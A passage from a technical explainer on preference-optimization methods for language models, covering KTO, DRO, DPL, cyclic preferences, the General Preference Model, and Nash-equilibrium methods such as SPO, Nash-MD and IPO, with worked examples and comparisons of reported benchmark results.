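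Now suppose that all four answers give dangerous medical advice, with A the least dangerous. The ranking is still A, B, C, D, so the list likelihood still raises A. KTO receives four bad labels and pushes all four answers down, by about 0.25 each. That probability has to go to other answers, and the labels don't determine whether the policy will write a safe answer or another dangerous one.

DRO can lose this information even though it uses the same labels. If all four rewards are 0, V(x) can also be 0, and the loss is then zero for a policy identical to the reference. The same is true of four good answers when V(x) = 1. KTO can learn that all the answers to one prompt were bad because it uses a baseline shared between prompts. But it may therefore treat an acceptable answer to a very hard prompt the same as a careless answer to an easy one.

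### KTO's own experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. Their data came from AnthropicHH, OpenAssistant and SHP, a set of preferences between two comments on the same Reddit post. They split every pair into one good answer and one bad one. To evaluate the models, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' output with preferred answers from the datasets.

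KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size when both followed instruction tuning. Without instruction tuning, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. Models trained with DPO alone tended to produce rambling answers that invented whole conversations, while KTO alone kept answers at roughly their original length.

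The largest gains came from training a 7-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Mistral for one pass through UltraFeedback. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K has math word problems, BBH has varied reasoning tasks, and TydiQA has questions in several languages.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 57.2 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
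| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 58.5 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, logarithmic value function | 58.3 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

The version in the last row used the same labels and the same kind of reference point as KTO, but it barely outperformed DPO. KTO's advantage here therefore seems to come from the shape of its loss, which gives little weight to answers that the policy scores very wrongly, rather than from the switch to binary labels. The binary labels still contained enough information for KTO's loss to work.

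To test KTO with few good examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed up to 90% of the good answers from the training data for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They raised λ_good to 13.33 to compensate for the largest cut, and KTO still beat DPO. Neither the good nor the bad answers alone explain this result. In a separate test with only good answers, KTO averaged 29.6 or 31.1 over six benchmarks, depending on β, compared with 29.7 for plain imitation.

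They also used KTO to train Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant with only one answer per prompt, which reduced the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the dataset's 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the answers and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of nearly 4 points either way, so the differences could be due to chance. When human raters judged the two models trained on all the data, with 214 comparisons each, the gap was larger and statistically significant, at 72.9% for KTO and 62.1% for DPO.

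### Comparisons by other groups

KTO did less well in the tests by Jung and colleagues, who used StableLM 2 1.6B and Mistral 7B. On AnthropicHH, it improved the win rate by about half as much as DPO did. The classifier loss with its shifted baseline beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the result above, in which a logarithmic loss did much worse than KTO. One possible reason is that Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend as a starting point for KTO.

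Jung and colleagues also simulated user feedback by taking UltraFeedback answers from a single model and labelling only those with the top helpfulness grade as good. KTO did not improve StableLM on two of the three datasets made this way. BCO did better with prompt weights than without them on all three, for both models. On one of the datasets, StableLM's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 12.2% with the plain classifier loss and 16.2% with the full method. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to four base models in the conference version and again found consistent gains.

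Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO won 63.4% of comparisons at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger. But DRO trained on numerical grades, while KTO trained only on labels for whether each grade was above the batch average, so the gap may come from the grades, the baseline or both. In a more direct test of the baseline, giving DRO a single value for the whole batch lowered its win rate over the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%. UltraFeedback also has several answers to each prompt, which makes V easier to learn than it would be from real data with one answer per prompt.

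More recent papers apply KTO in new settings. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO's loss to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to models that refine a whole text in stages instead of writing token by token. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* changes the classifier loss to reduce the bias from batch-based reference points. These papers show that researchers still find the methods useful, but they don't show that labels work better than pairs.

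### Cheap labels or informative ones?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that good-or-bad labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful than preferences. This is plausible, since users can supply them while using a product, but the experiments on KTO, BCO and DRO don't test it. They all used labels or scores derived from existing preference pairs or from UltraFeedback's grades. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from users who choose to click, and some reflect the topic or the user's mood rather than the answer.

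A proof supports the argument about contradictory preferences. DPO's optimal policy can favour the minority's choice if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. KTO with equal weights always moves the odds towards the majority's choice when each pair is split into two labels. But the proof covers only the direction of an update, so it doesn't establish the quality of the final model, and the experiments don't vary the amount of noise. It also matters whether people in the minority are mistaken or simply want something else, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They expect DPO to do better when preferences have little noise and few contradictions.

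On the other side, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, object that binary labels throw away degree. About 17% of UltraFeedback's pairs have roughly equal grades, and the two answers in such a pair can both be excellent or both be poor. Their method, Diverse Preference Learning (DPL), keeps the pairs and uses the grades to decide what to do with each. Its loss has three terms:

L_DPL = −α · log π(y_w|x) − γ · log σ( q_w − q_l ) − η · log( 1 − π(y_l|x) )

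The loss has three terms. The first trains the model to imitate the better answer, the second compares the two answers' scores q, and the third makes the worse answer less likely. If both grades are at least 7 out of 10, only the first term applies. If both are below 4, only the third applies. If one answer is good and the other bad, all three apply with full weight. The loss uses no reference policy. In one version, q is proportional to the answer's average log-probability per token, as in SimPO. In the other, q is proportional to the answer's log-odds, as in ORPO, which combines imitation with a comparison of odds.

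Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3 Mini with each method and compared the resulting models with a sixth, which was trained only to imitate good answers. The first two columns below give the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o rated each model's answer the best of the six, with ties split between the tied models.

| Method | UltraFeedback | News summaries | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 13.2 | 13.4 | 10.9 |
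| ORPO | 13.3 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| KTO | 17.1 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| DPL, average log-probability | 17.7 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| DPL, log-odds | 21.3 | 22.9 | 16.2 |

DPL with log-odds clearly performed best, so grades can evidently be useful. The other version of DPL used the same grades in the same way but only matched KTO, or did worse than it on summaries. The choice of score therefore seems to matter at least as much as the grades themselves. KTO, which uses only labels, also beat both ordinary pair losses. Nath and colleagues were testing their own method on one small model, so a neutral comparison at a larger scale could well produce a different order.

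The objection is weaker when many people judge the same answer, because the share of thumbs-up measures degree, and a model trained with a logarithmic loss can learn that share. It is strongest when developers already have grades and use a threshold to reduce them to good or bad. Even then, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, KTO could give more weight to answers with grades far from the threshold.

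### Practical differences from relative judgements

| Data | What developers need | What has to hold | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers | One answer per prompt, with both labels somewhere in the dataset | "Good" means much the same on every prompt | Implicit rewards fall for good answers as well as bad; quality drops on topics with mostly bad labels |
| Preference pairs | Two answers to the same prompt | Differences between scores explain the choices | The lead of preferred answers grows while their probability falls |
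| Ranked lists | Several answers in a reliable order | The odds between two answers don't depend on the others | Training mostly reorders poor or nearly identical answers |
| Graded answers | Several numbers per prompt for most losses | Equal gaps in grade mean equal gaps in quality | The grader's scores rise while other judges see no gain |

The learning rate is the first thing to check when using KTO. The best value is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 0.000005. If the rate is too high, the implicit rewards of good and bad answers both decline. Developers should plot the two averages separately, because a single curve for the gap between them would hide this problem. KTO also needs at least two examples in each batch it uses to estimate the reference point.

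Splitting pairs into separate labels is risky because it can mark a good answer as bad. The pair "A over B" becomes a good label for A and a bad one for B, even though B has a grade of 0.8, and KTO will then push B's probability down about as hard as D's. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their own use of this conversion naive. Where grades exist, a fixed threshold is safer because it can label both A and B good.

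## When one score per answer is not enough

The losses described so far, whether they use pairs, lists, grades or labels, all assume that the judgements reflect a single score for each answer. This assumption fails if annotators choose a over b, b over c and c over a, because a's score would have to be higher than b's, b's higher than c's, and c's higher than a's.

### The general preference function

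Rosset and colleagues assume only a general preference function P(y over y' | x), which returns a probability from 0 to 1 for any two answers that the training procedure asks about. Tsai and colleagues write out the one condition on it:

P(y over y' | x) + P(y' over y | x) = 1

An answer therefore has a 0.5 probability of being preferred to itself. P(a over b) and P(b over c) put no limits on P(a over c). Rosset and colleagues even allow a cycle in which a is preferred to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 1.

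The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. It sets P(y over y' | x) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y') ), and this meets the condition because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. But it also ties the probabilities together, since the log-odds have to add up:

log-odds(a over c) = log-odds(a over b) + log-odds(b over c)

If a beats b 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and b beats c 80% of the time (4 to 1), then under Bradley–Terry the odds of a beating c are 36 to 1, or 97.3%. A general preference function could assign any probability to a beating c. For ten answers, it has 45 free probabilities, one per pair, while Bradley–Terry has nine free score differences.

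The assumption places few restrictions on the preferences themselves, but it requires a way to compare any two answers. That includes answers the policy has just written, so a fixed dataset of pairs isn't enough. Rosset and colleagues see the setup as an idealised version of training with a language model, or people, available to judge new answers.

### What Bradley–Terry does with a cycle

Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 80% of the time, and c beats a 70% of the time, and annotators have judged each pair equally often. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each answer's predicted total of wins equal its observed total. Each answer's win probabilities against its two opponents add up to 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 for a, 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 for b and 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 for c, so b and c get the same score. If we set that score to 0, a's score r must satisfy 2σ(r) = 1.2, which gives r = log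 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

| Preference | True probability | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 90% | 60% |
| b over c | 80% | 50% |
| c over a | 70% | 40% |

A policy that maximises the score always answers a, which loses to c 70% of the time. With a KL penalty (β = 0.1) and a reference policy that gives the three answers equal probability, the best policy still answers a about 97% of the time.

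The score's choice, a, is still the single answer that does best against its strongest opponent, since b loses to a 90% of the time and c loses to b 80% of the time. Only a policy that mixes the three answers in the right proportions avoids losing, on average, to any of them.

The fit also depends on how often the annotators judged each pair. If they had judged a against c four times as often as each of the other pairs, c would have the highest score, and a and b would tie. The policy would then always answer c, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

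Cycles aren't the only problem. Say that a beats both b and c 51% of the time, and b beats c 99% of the time. With balanced data, the totals are 1.02 for a, 1.48 for b and 0.50 for c, so b gets the highest score even though a majority prefers a to each of the others. Scores in the order a, b, c would match every majority here, but the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't find them. (One could argue that b is the better choice anyway, because it loses narrowly and wins by a lot.)

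A cycle of preferences matters for training only if it is at the top. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beats each of them, with probabilities of 51% to 53%. With balanced data, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these probabilities correctly ranks the fourth answer first.

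### How cycles arise

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. In the Condorcet paradox, a third of the population ranks the answers a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a.

Pooling can't produce every cycle, though. Anyone with a strict ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three shares can't add up to more than 2. They add up to exactly 2 in the Condorcet example but to 2.4 in the example with 90%, 80% and 70%, so some annotators in the second example must contradict themselves.

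Even one annotator's choices can form a cycle if the annotator uses several criteria. Suppose the answers rank a, b, c for accuracy, b, c, a for clarity and c, a, b for brevity, and the annotator picks whichever answer is better on two of the three. This annotator chooses a over b, b over c and c over a every time. Ignoring small differences can also produce a cycle. Suppose a is slightly more accurate than b, and b slightly more accurate than c, but a is longer than b and b is longer than c. An annotator who ignores slight differences in accuracy and picks the shorter answer chooses b over a and c over b. But the difference in accuracy between a and c is large enough to count, so the annotator chooses a over c.

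### How common they are

Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also drew random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% produced a cycle.

Their theorem for longer lists supposes that each of m people (three or more) draws a ranking of n answers from the Luce model, which has the same formula as the Plackett–Luce model, with a weight λ in place of exp(r). If all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, then

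P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

which approaches certainty as the list grows. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of people and on the limits, and the theorem gives no values for them, so it doesn't settle whether four or eight answers are many.

Tsai and colleagues cite this result as a reason to give up scores, but it supports that conclusion less than it appears to. Any two answers in such a ranking follow the Bradley–Terry model, so one score per answer describes the population exactly, and the cycles arise only because m people are asked. If three people rank three equally good answers at random, their majority verdicts form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Eight answers contain 56 triples, so about three of those would be cyclic on average. The theorem is a good reason to be careful with small panels and long lists, but it isn't evidence that the preferences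 of a large public are cyclic.

There is little direct evidence of cycles in human preferences. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence of cycles in real data, but they don't report how often cycles occur in human judgements of language-model answers.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models at a time and had a language model judge compare each pair of their answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. They averaged the judge's preferences over both orders of presenting each pair and counted the prompts on which the results were inconsistent.

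| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (far apart) | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that flipped a coin for each pair of three answers would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to that, and the order of the answers affected its verdicts on more than 96% of the prompts. Both judges date from 2023, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

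Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a much higher figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but they measure something different. For each pair of answers, they draw an arrow from the loser to the winner, or arrows in both directions if the verdict changes with the order of the answers. They then count the answers in any group of three or more where one can follow arrows from every answer to every other, excluding groups in which all the pairs are ties. If a beats b, and c ties with both, all three answers count as non-transitive, although one would expect these verdicts from a judge that finds c hard to place. The figure is also a share of answers, while Xu and colleagues report a share of prompts.

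### Building a preference function

The simplest preference function is a language model with a prompt that asks which of two answers is better. Its probability of naming the first answer can serve as a preference, but this usually changes with the order. Let q(y,y') be the probability that it picks y when y comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives

P(y over y' | x) = ½ · [ q(y,y') + 1 − q(y',y) ]

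If the model picks y with probability 0.8 when y comes first, and y' with probability 0.5 when y' comes first, the two probabilities sum to 1.3. Averaging over both orders gives 0.65 for y and 0.35 for y', which satisfies the condition on P but doesn't guarantee that 0.65 is sensible. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4-Turbo, averaging produced 17% to 44% fewer inconsistent cases than using one order at random. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it produced slightly more.

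A pair model learns the comparison from labelled pairs instead. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs. One joins the prompt and both answers into one text and trains a classifier on top of a language model. The other prompts the model to output 1 or 2 and trains the score of a chosen token. Both designs can represent cycles. Developers shuffle the order of the answers in training, but according to Zhang and colleagues the predictions still depend heavily on it. Pair models also need more computation. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 passes, while a reward model can score all eight in eight passes.

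### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues' own General Preference Model (GPM) keeps the cost of a reward model. It reads each answer once, together with the prompt, and turns it into a short list of numbers called an embedding. With two numbers per answer, v = (v₁, v₂), the log-odds of preferring y to y' are

g(y,y') = v₁·v'₂ − v₂·v'₁

and P(y over y' | x) = σ( g(y,y') ). Swapping the answers reverses the sign of g, so the probabilities for the two orders always add up to one. If the second number is 1 for every answer, g is v₁ − v'₁, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

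Two numbers per answer are enough to reproduce the cycle above exactly:

| Answer | Embedding |
|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 2.197) |
| c | (−0.631, −0.847) |

For a against b, g is 1 × 2.197 − 0 × 0 = 2.197, and σ(2.197) = 0.9. The same calculation gives 1.386 for b against c and 0.847 for c against a, which are the log-odds of 80% and 70%.

With longer embeddings, g is the sum of several such terms, one for each pair of numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove that embeddings of 2K numbers can represent any set of preferences between K answers. In practice they used two to eight numbers, scaled every embedding to length 1, and multiplied each term by a weight that the model computes from the prompt alone. They suggest that the terms may come to represent different qualities, such as helpfulness or style. Training works as it does for a reward model, with g in place of the difference in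 rewards.

The GPM processes each answer separately, so unlike a pair model, it can't use one solution to find an error in the other.

### What the GPM gained

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models and GPMs on the same 80,000 or so preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two answers.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | GPM, 2 numbers | 4 | 6 | 8 |
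|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

The gain is large for the small model and modest for the larger one. With the larger model, the GPM with eight numbers did better on the two chat categories and slightly worse on safety and reasoning. The gain can't come from representing cycles, because RewardBench consists of separate pairs and so contains none. The prompt-dependent weights don't explain it either, since the small model with two numbers scored 80.4 without them. Perhaps a richer output makes ordinary preferences easier to learn.

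A test of cyclic preferences used four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each, built from UltraFeedback's aspect grades by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. For example, answer a beats b on honesty, b beats c on helpfulness, and c beats a on honesty. The GPM got 100% of the preferences right in all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model got 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

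Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but scores can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of three. The highest accuracy one could expect on such triples is therefore 66.7%, and three of the four results come close. The perfect results are also limited evidence, because the models trained for 50 passes and were tested on other pairs from the same dataset. The experiment confirms that the GPM can fit cycles, but not that people have them, since no annotator expressed these preferences as a set. Zhang and colleagues also print a few UltraFeedback examples to argue that cycles can occur without a change of criterion.

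### Training a policy with the GPM

Their training method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), works in rounds. The current policy π_t writes K answers to each prompt, and each answer gets its average log-odds against all K:

ĝ(y_i) = (1/K) · Σ_k g(y_i, y_k)

The next policy then minimises

L_GPO = ( log[ π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] − ĝ(y)/β )²

The exact loss also contains the logarithm of a normalising constant, which Zhang and colleagues set to zero.

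The cyclic example shows how this differs from maximising a fixed score. If the policy writes the three answers equally often, their average log-odds are 0.45 for a, −0.27 for b and −0.18 for c, so the first round raises a, as training with a reward model would. Once the policy writes a 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the averages are 0.14 for a, −1.62 for b and 0.54 for c. Now c gets the strongest push because it beats a, the most common answer, whereas maximising a fixed score would have kept raising a.

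Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds with GPO and with SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), an earlier method that uses probabilities of winning instead of log-odds. The preferences came from a Bradley–Terry model (BT) or a GPM, each with 2 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates in percent against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 after the third round, with GPT-4-Turbo also as the judge.

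| Preference model | Method | Win rate, BT | Win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, BT | Length-controlled, GPM | Average length, BT | Average length, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SPPO | 42.1 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 36.1 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B | GPO | 44.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 37.7 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B | SPPO | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| 8B | GPO | 38.6 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

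Across the three rounds, the GPM had the higher unadjusted win rate in all twelve such comparisons and the lower length-controlled rate in ten. Its answers were longer every time, which probably accounts for much of its lead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPM may better recognise the value of thorough answers. That could be true, but with the 8-billion-parameter GPM, the MT-Bench score after the third round of GPO was 7.54, down from 8.03 before training, while the Bradley–Terry run reached 8.26.

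They also tried a version of GPO that divides the change in log-probability by the answer's length. After one round, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the length-controlled rates were 45.55% for the GPM and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry. On this evidence, a preference function that can represent cycles has not yet produced a clearly better policy.

### Are the cycles only noise?

A sceptic can explain most of the measured cycles without intransitive preferences. In Xu and colleagues' data, cycles were most common among models of similar quality, and they became more frequent as the order of the answers mattered more. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, they found no cycle among 20 models. A Bradley–Terry ranking from the full tournament agreed better with human rankings than AlpacaEval's comparison with one fixed model did (a rank correlation of 96.4% against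 95.0%, both adjusted for length).

Yu and colleagues tested the idea more directly by removing cycles from training data. Within each group of mutually reachable answers, they ordered the answers by number of wins, deleted the verdicts that conflicted with that order (about a fifth of the data), and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the rest. On their broad measure, the judge's rate of non-transitivity fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, and its agreement with people rose by 0.6 percentage points. If the deleted verdicts had reflected real human preferences, agreement should have fallen. But the rise is too small to prove much, and people agree with each other only about 66% of the time on this kind of comparison.

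Scores also have practical advantages. Every comparison that involves an answer helps to estimate its score, so a few wrong verdicts matter less. Developers can sort answers by score and read the top ones to see what the reward model overrates. A general preference function doesn't provide such a ranking, and because it is more flexible, it can learn an annotator's errors on individual pairs.

Collecting more judgements doesn't average out disagreement between people. In the Condorcet example, the shares are still two thirds each after a million judgements. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on prompts where all three verdicts stayed the same in both orders, so position bias can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge weighs different criteria in different pairs. Aggregate results can hide cycles because those on different prompts can cancel out, but a policy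 still has to answer each prompt separately.

Asking the annotator to think harder doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Xu and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, as did allowing ties. A checklist helped slightly.

### Testing for cycles beyond noise

Developers can check with a fairly small test whether their own annotator has stable cycles. They could take 200 prompts, sample three answers to each from the policy they want to train, and have the annotator compare each pair once in each order, for a total of 1,200 verdicts. Testing triples makes sense because Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. With ties, a longer cycle can exist without containing a cycle of three, and Yu and colleagues' method of following arrows will find it if developers leave the ties out.

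If 5% of the triples look cyclic, there are ten to examine. Many will be accidents, so the next step is to collect new verdicts on those triples, half with the two answers shown in each order, and to ignore the old verdicts. Repeating the same request to a model at temperature zero (with no randomness in its output) mostly reproduces the first verdict, so it is better to vary the wording or use several annotators. If all three pairs are toss-ups, a cycle will reappear in the same direction only one time in eight.

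A cycle is only as well established as its weakest preference. Suppose 20 new verdicts on each of three pairs split 18 to 2, 16 to 4 and 14 to 6. A fair coin gives 14 or more heads in 20 flips 5.8% of the time, so there may be no real preference in the last pair, and therefore no cycle. If 40 verdicts on that pair split 28 to 12, the same proportion, the chance of a fair coin giving at least 28 heads would be 0.8%.

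For cycles that survive, adding up the three proportions helps identify the cause. A total clearly above 2 means that at least some annotators contradict themselves. If the only annotator is a model, people should check whether they share its preferences, because a model can make the same mistake consistently. If the total is 2 or less, the cause may be disagreement between consistent annotators, which people can check by looking at each annotator's verdicts.

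The last check is whether the cycle affects training. Developers can fit Bradley–Terry scores to half of the verdicts and use the other half to see whether the top-scoring answer loses to any other. If it rarely does, one score per answer is probably enough for that data.

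## Aiming for a model that no other model beats

In the cycle with win rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, any policy that always gives the same answer loses most of the time to some other policy. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) therefore look for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy, rather than one that gets the highest score.

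### The preference game

Write P(π over π') for the average of P(y over y' | x) over prompts, with π writing y and π' writing y'. Two players each choose a policy. One receives P(π over π') and the other receives the rest, 1 − P(π over π'). The policy to look for does best against its strongest opponent:

π* = argmax over π of [ min over π' of P(π over π') ]

Because the rules treat both players alike, the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that the worst result of π* is exactly one half. If both players use π*, neither gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) call π* the minimax winner, an older term from voting theory, in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

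For the cycle, the equilibrium must mix the answers so that none of them wins more than half the time against the mixture. Answer a's win probability is 0.4 above one half against b and 0.2 below it against c, so c must be twice as likely as b. Answer b's is 0.4 below one half against a and 0.3 above it against c, so a must be three quarters as likely as c. The probabilities are 1/3 for a, 2/9 for b and 4/9 for c.

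| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 × 1/3 | 0.9 × 2/9 | 0.3 × 4/9 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.1 × 1/3 | 0.5 × 2/9 | 0.8 × 4/9 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.7 × 1/3 | 0.2 × 2/9 | 0.5 × 4/9 | 0.5 |

Every answer wins half the time against this mixture, and so does every policy.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against the policy, minus the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. A policy that always answers *a* has a gap of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the equilibrium has a gap of zero.

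In the original two-stage procedure, developers fit a preference model to a dataset of pairs and then search for its equilibrium. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) warns that this search is more delicate than maximising a reward and needs cautious updates. In the cycle, for example, the best reply to a policy that always answers a is c, the best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a, so a policy that jumps to the best reply each time never settles.

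### SPO: a policy against its own samples

Training two models against each other takes extra memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one model is enough, because two players who start from the same policy would make the same updates. Their method, SPO, rewards an answer with its win rate against the policy's own samples, and then applies an exponential update:

r_t(x,y) = average of P(y over y' | x) over answers y' from π_t

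π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp( r_t(x,y)/η )

This solves the penalised objective from the derivation of DPO, with the current policy as the reference. Papers define η differently, but here it is always the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy, so a larger η means a smaller step.

Suppose the policy starts by writing a, b and c equally often. The reward of a is (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.567, and b and c each get 0.467. With η = 0.1, the update multiplies the odds of a against either of the others by e^(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.72, which gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. This moves the policy further from the equilibrium, where a has a probability of 1/3 and c is the most likely answer. Against the new policy, c has the highest reward (0.55), so the next updates start to raise the probability of c.

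| Round | a | b | c | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | a, wins 57% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | c, wins 55% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.28 | c, wins 63% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | b, wins 58% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.94 | b, wins 76% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.93 | b, wins 78% |
| Average of the six | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.56 | b, wins 54% |

The policy circles the equilibrium instead of approaching it, but the average of the six policies is much harder to beat than the latest one. In every round the policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so its average reward is one half. The exponential update is a no-regret method, meaning that over many rounds no fixed answer would have had a much higher average reward than the policy did. An answer's average reward is also its win rate against the average policy, so no answer can beat that policy much more than half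 the time.

This argument needs small steps. A standard bound for three answers and T rounds is that no answer's win rate against the average exceeds one half by more than η·log(3)/T + 1/(8η). With large steps (η = 0.1), the second term alone is 1.25, so the bound is uninformative, and the circles in the example keep widening. With smaller steps (η = 10) and 1,000 rounds, the best opponent wins at most 52.3% of the time.

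To use the average policy, developers would have to store the language model from every round and pick one at random for each prompt. The practical version of SPO instead returns the single policy that scores best on validation data, and the theorem doesn't cover that policy.

### Nash-MD: a penalty that stops the circling

Munos and colleagues change the game so that the last policy converges. Each player pays for moving away from the reference policy:

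P_τ(π over π') = P(π over π') − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ·KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

The new game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent), first mixes the current policy with the reference and then improves on the mixture:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−τ/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp( P(y over m_t)/η )

Unlike SPO, Nash-MD uses the mixture m_t as both the starting point of the update and the opponent. Munos and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy shrinks by a fraction τ/η in each round, apart from an error of at most 2/η². If η grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the error also goes to zero.

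The penalised equilibrium can still be narrowly beaten in the original game. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, it gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.39, 0.23 and 0.38, and a policy that always answers a beats it 51.3% of the time. A smaller τ brings the equilibrium closer to 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9 but slows convergence.

The mixture m_t is also hard to sample from, because its normalising constant, like Z(x), can't be computed. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes exact sampling as challenging in practice. Munos and colleagues approximate the mixture and train by policy gradient. The policy writes y, the approximate mixture writes y', and the update pushes log π(y|x) up or down with the weight

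P(y over y' | x) − ½ − τ·log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ]

### IPO, SPPO and INPO

Other methods turn the same ideas into losses that developers can minimise in much the same way as DPO. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they were partly concerned that DPO can drift to policies that always give the same answer. IPO maximises the win rate against a fixed policy μ, minus τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref). For a pair of answers drawn from μ, its loss is

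L_IPO = ( log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2τ) )²

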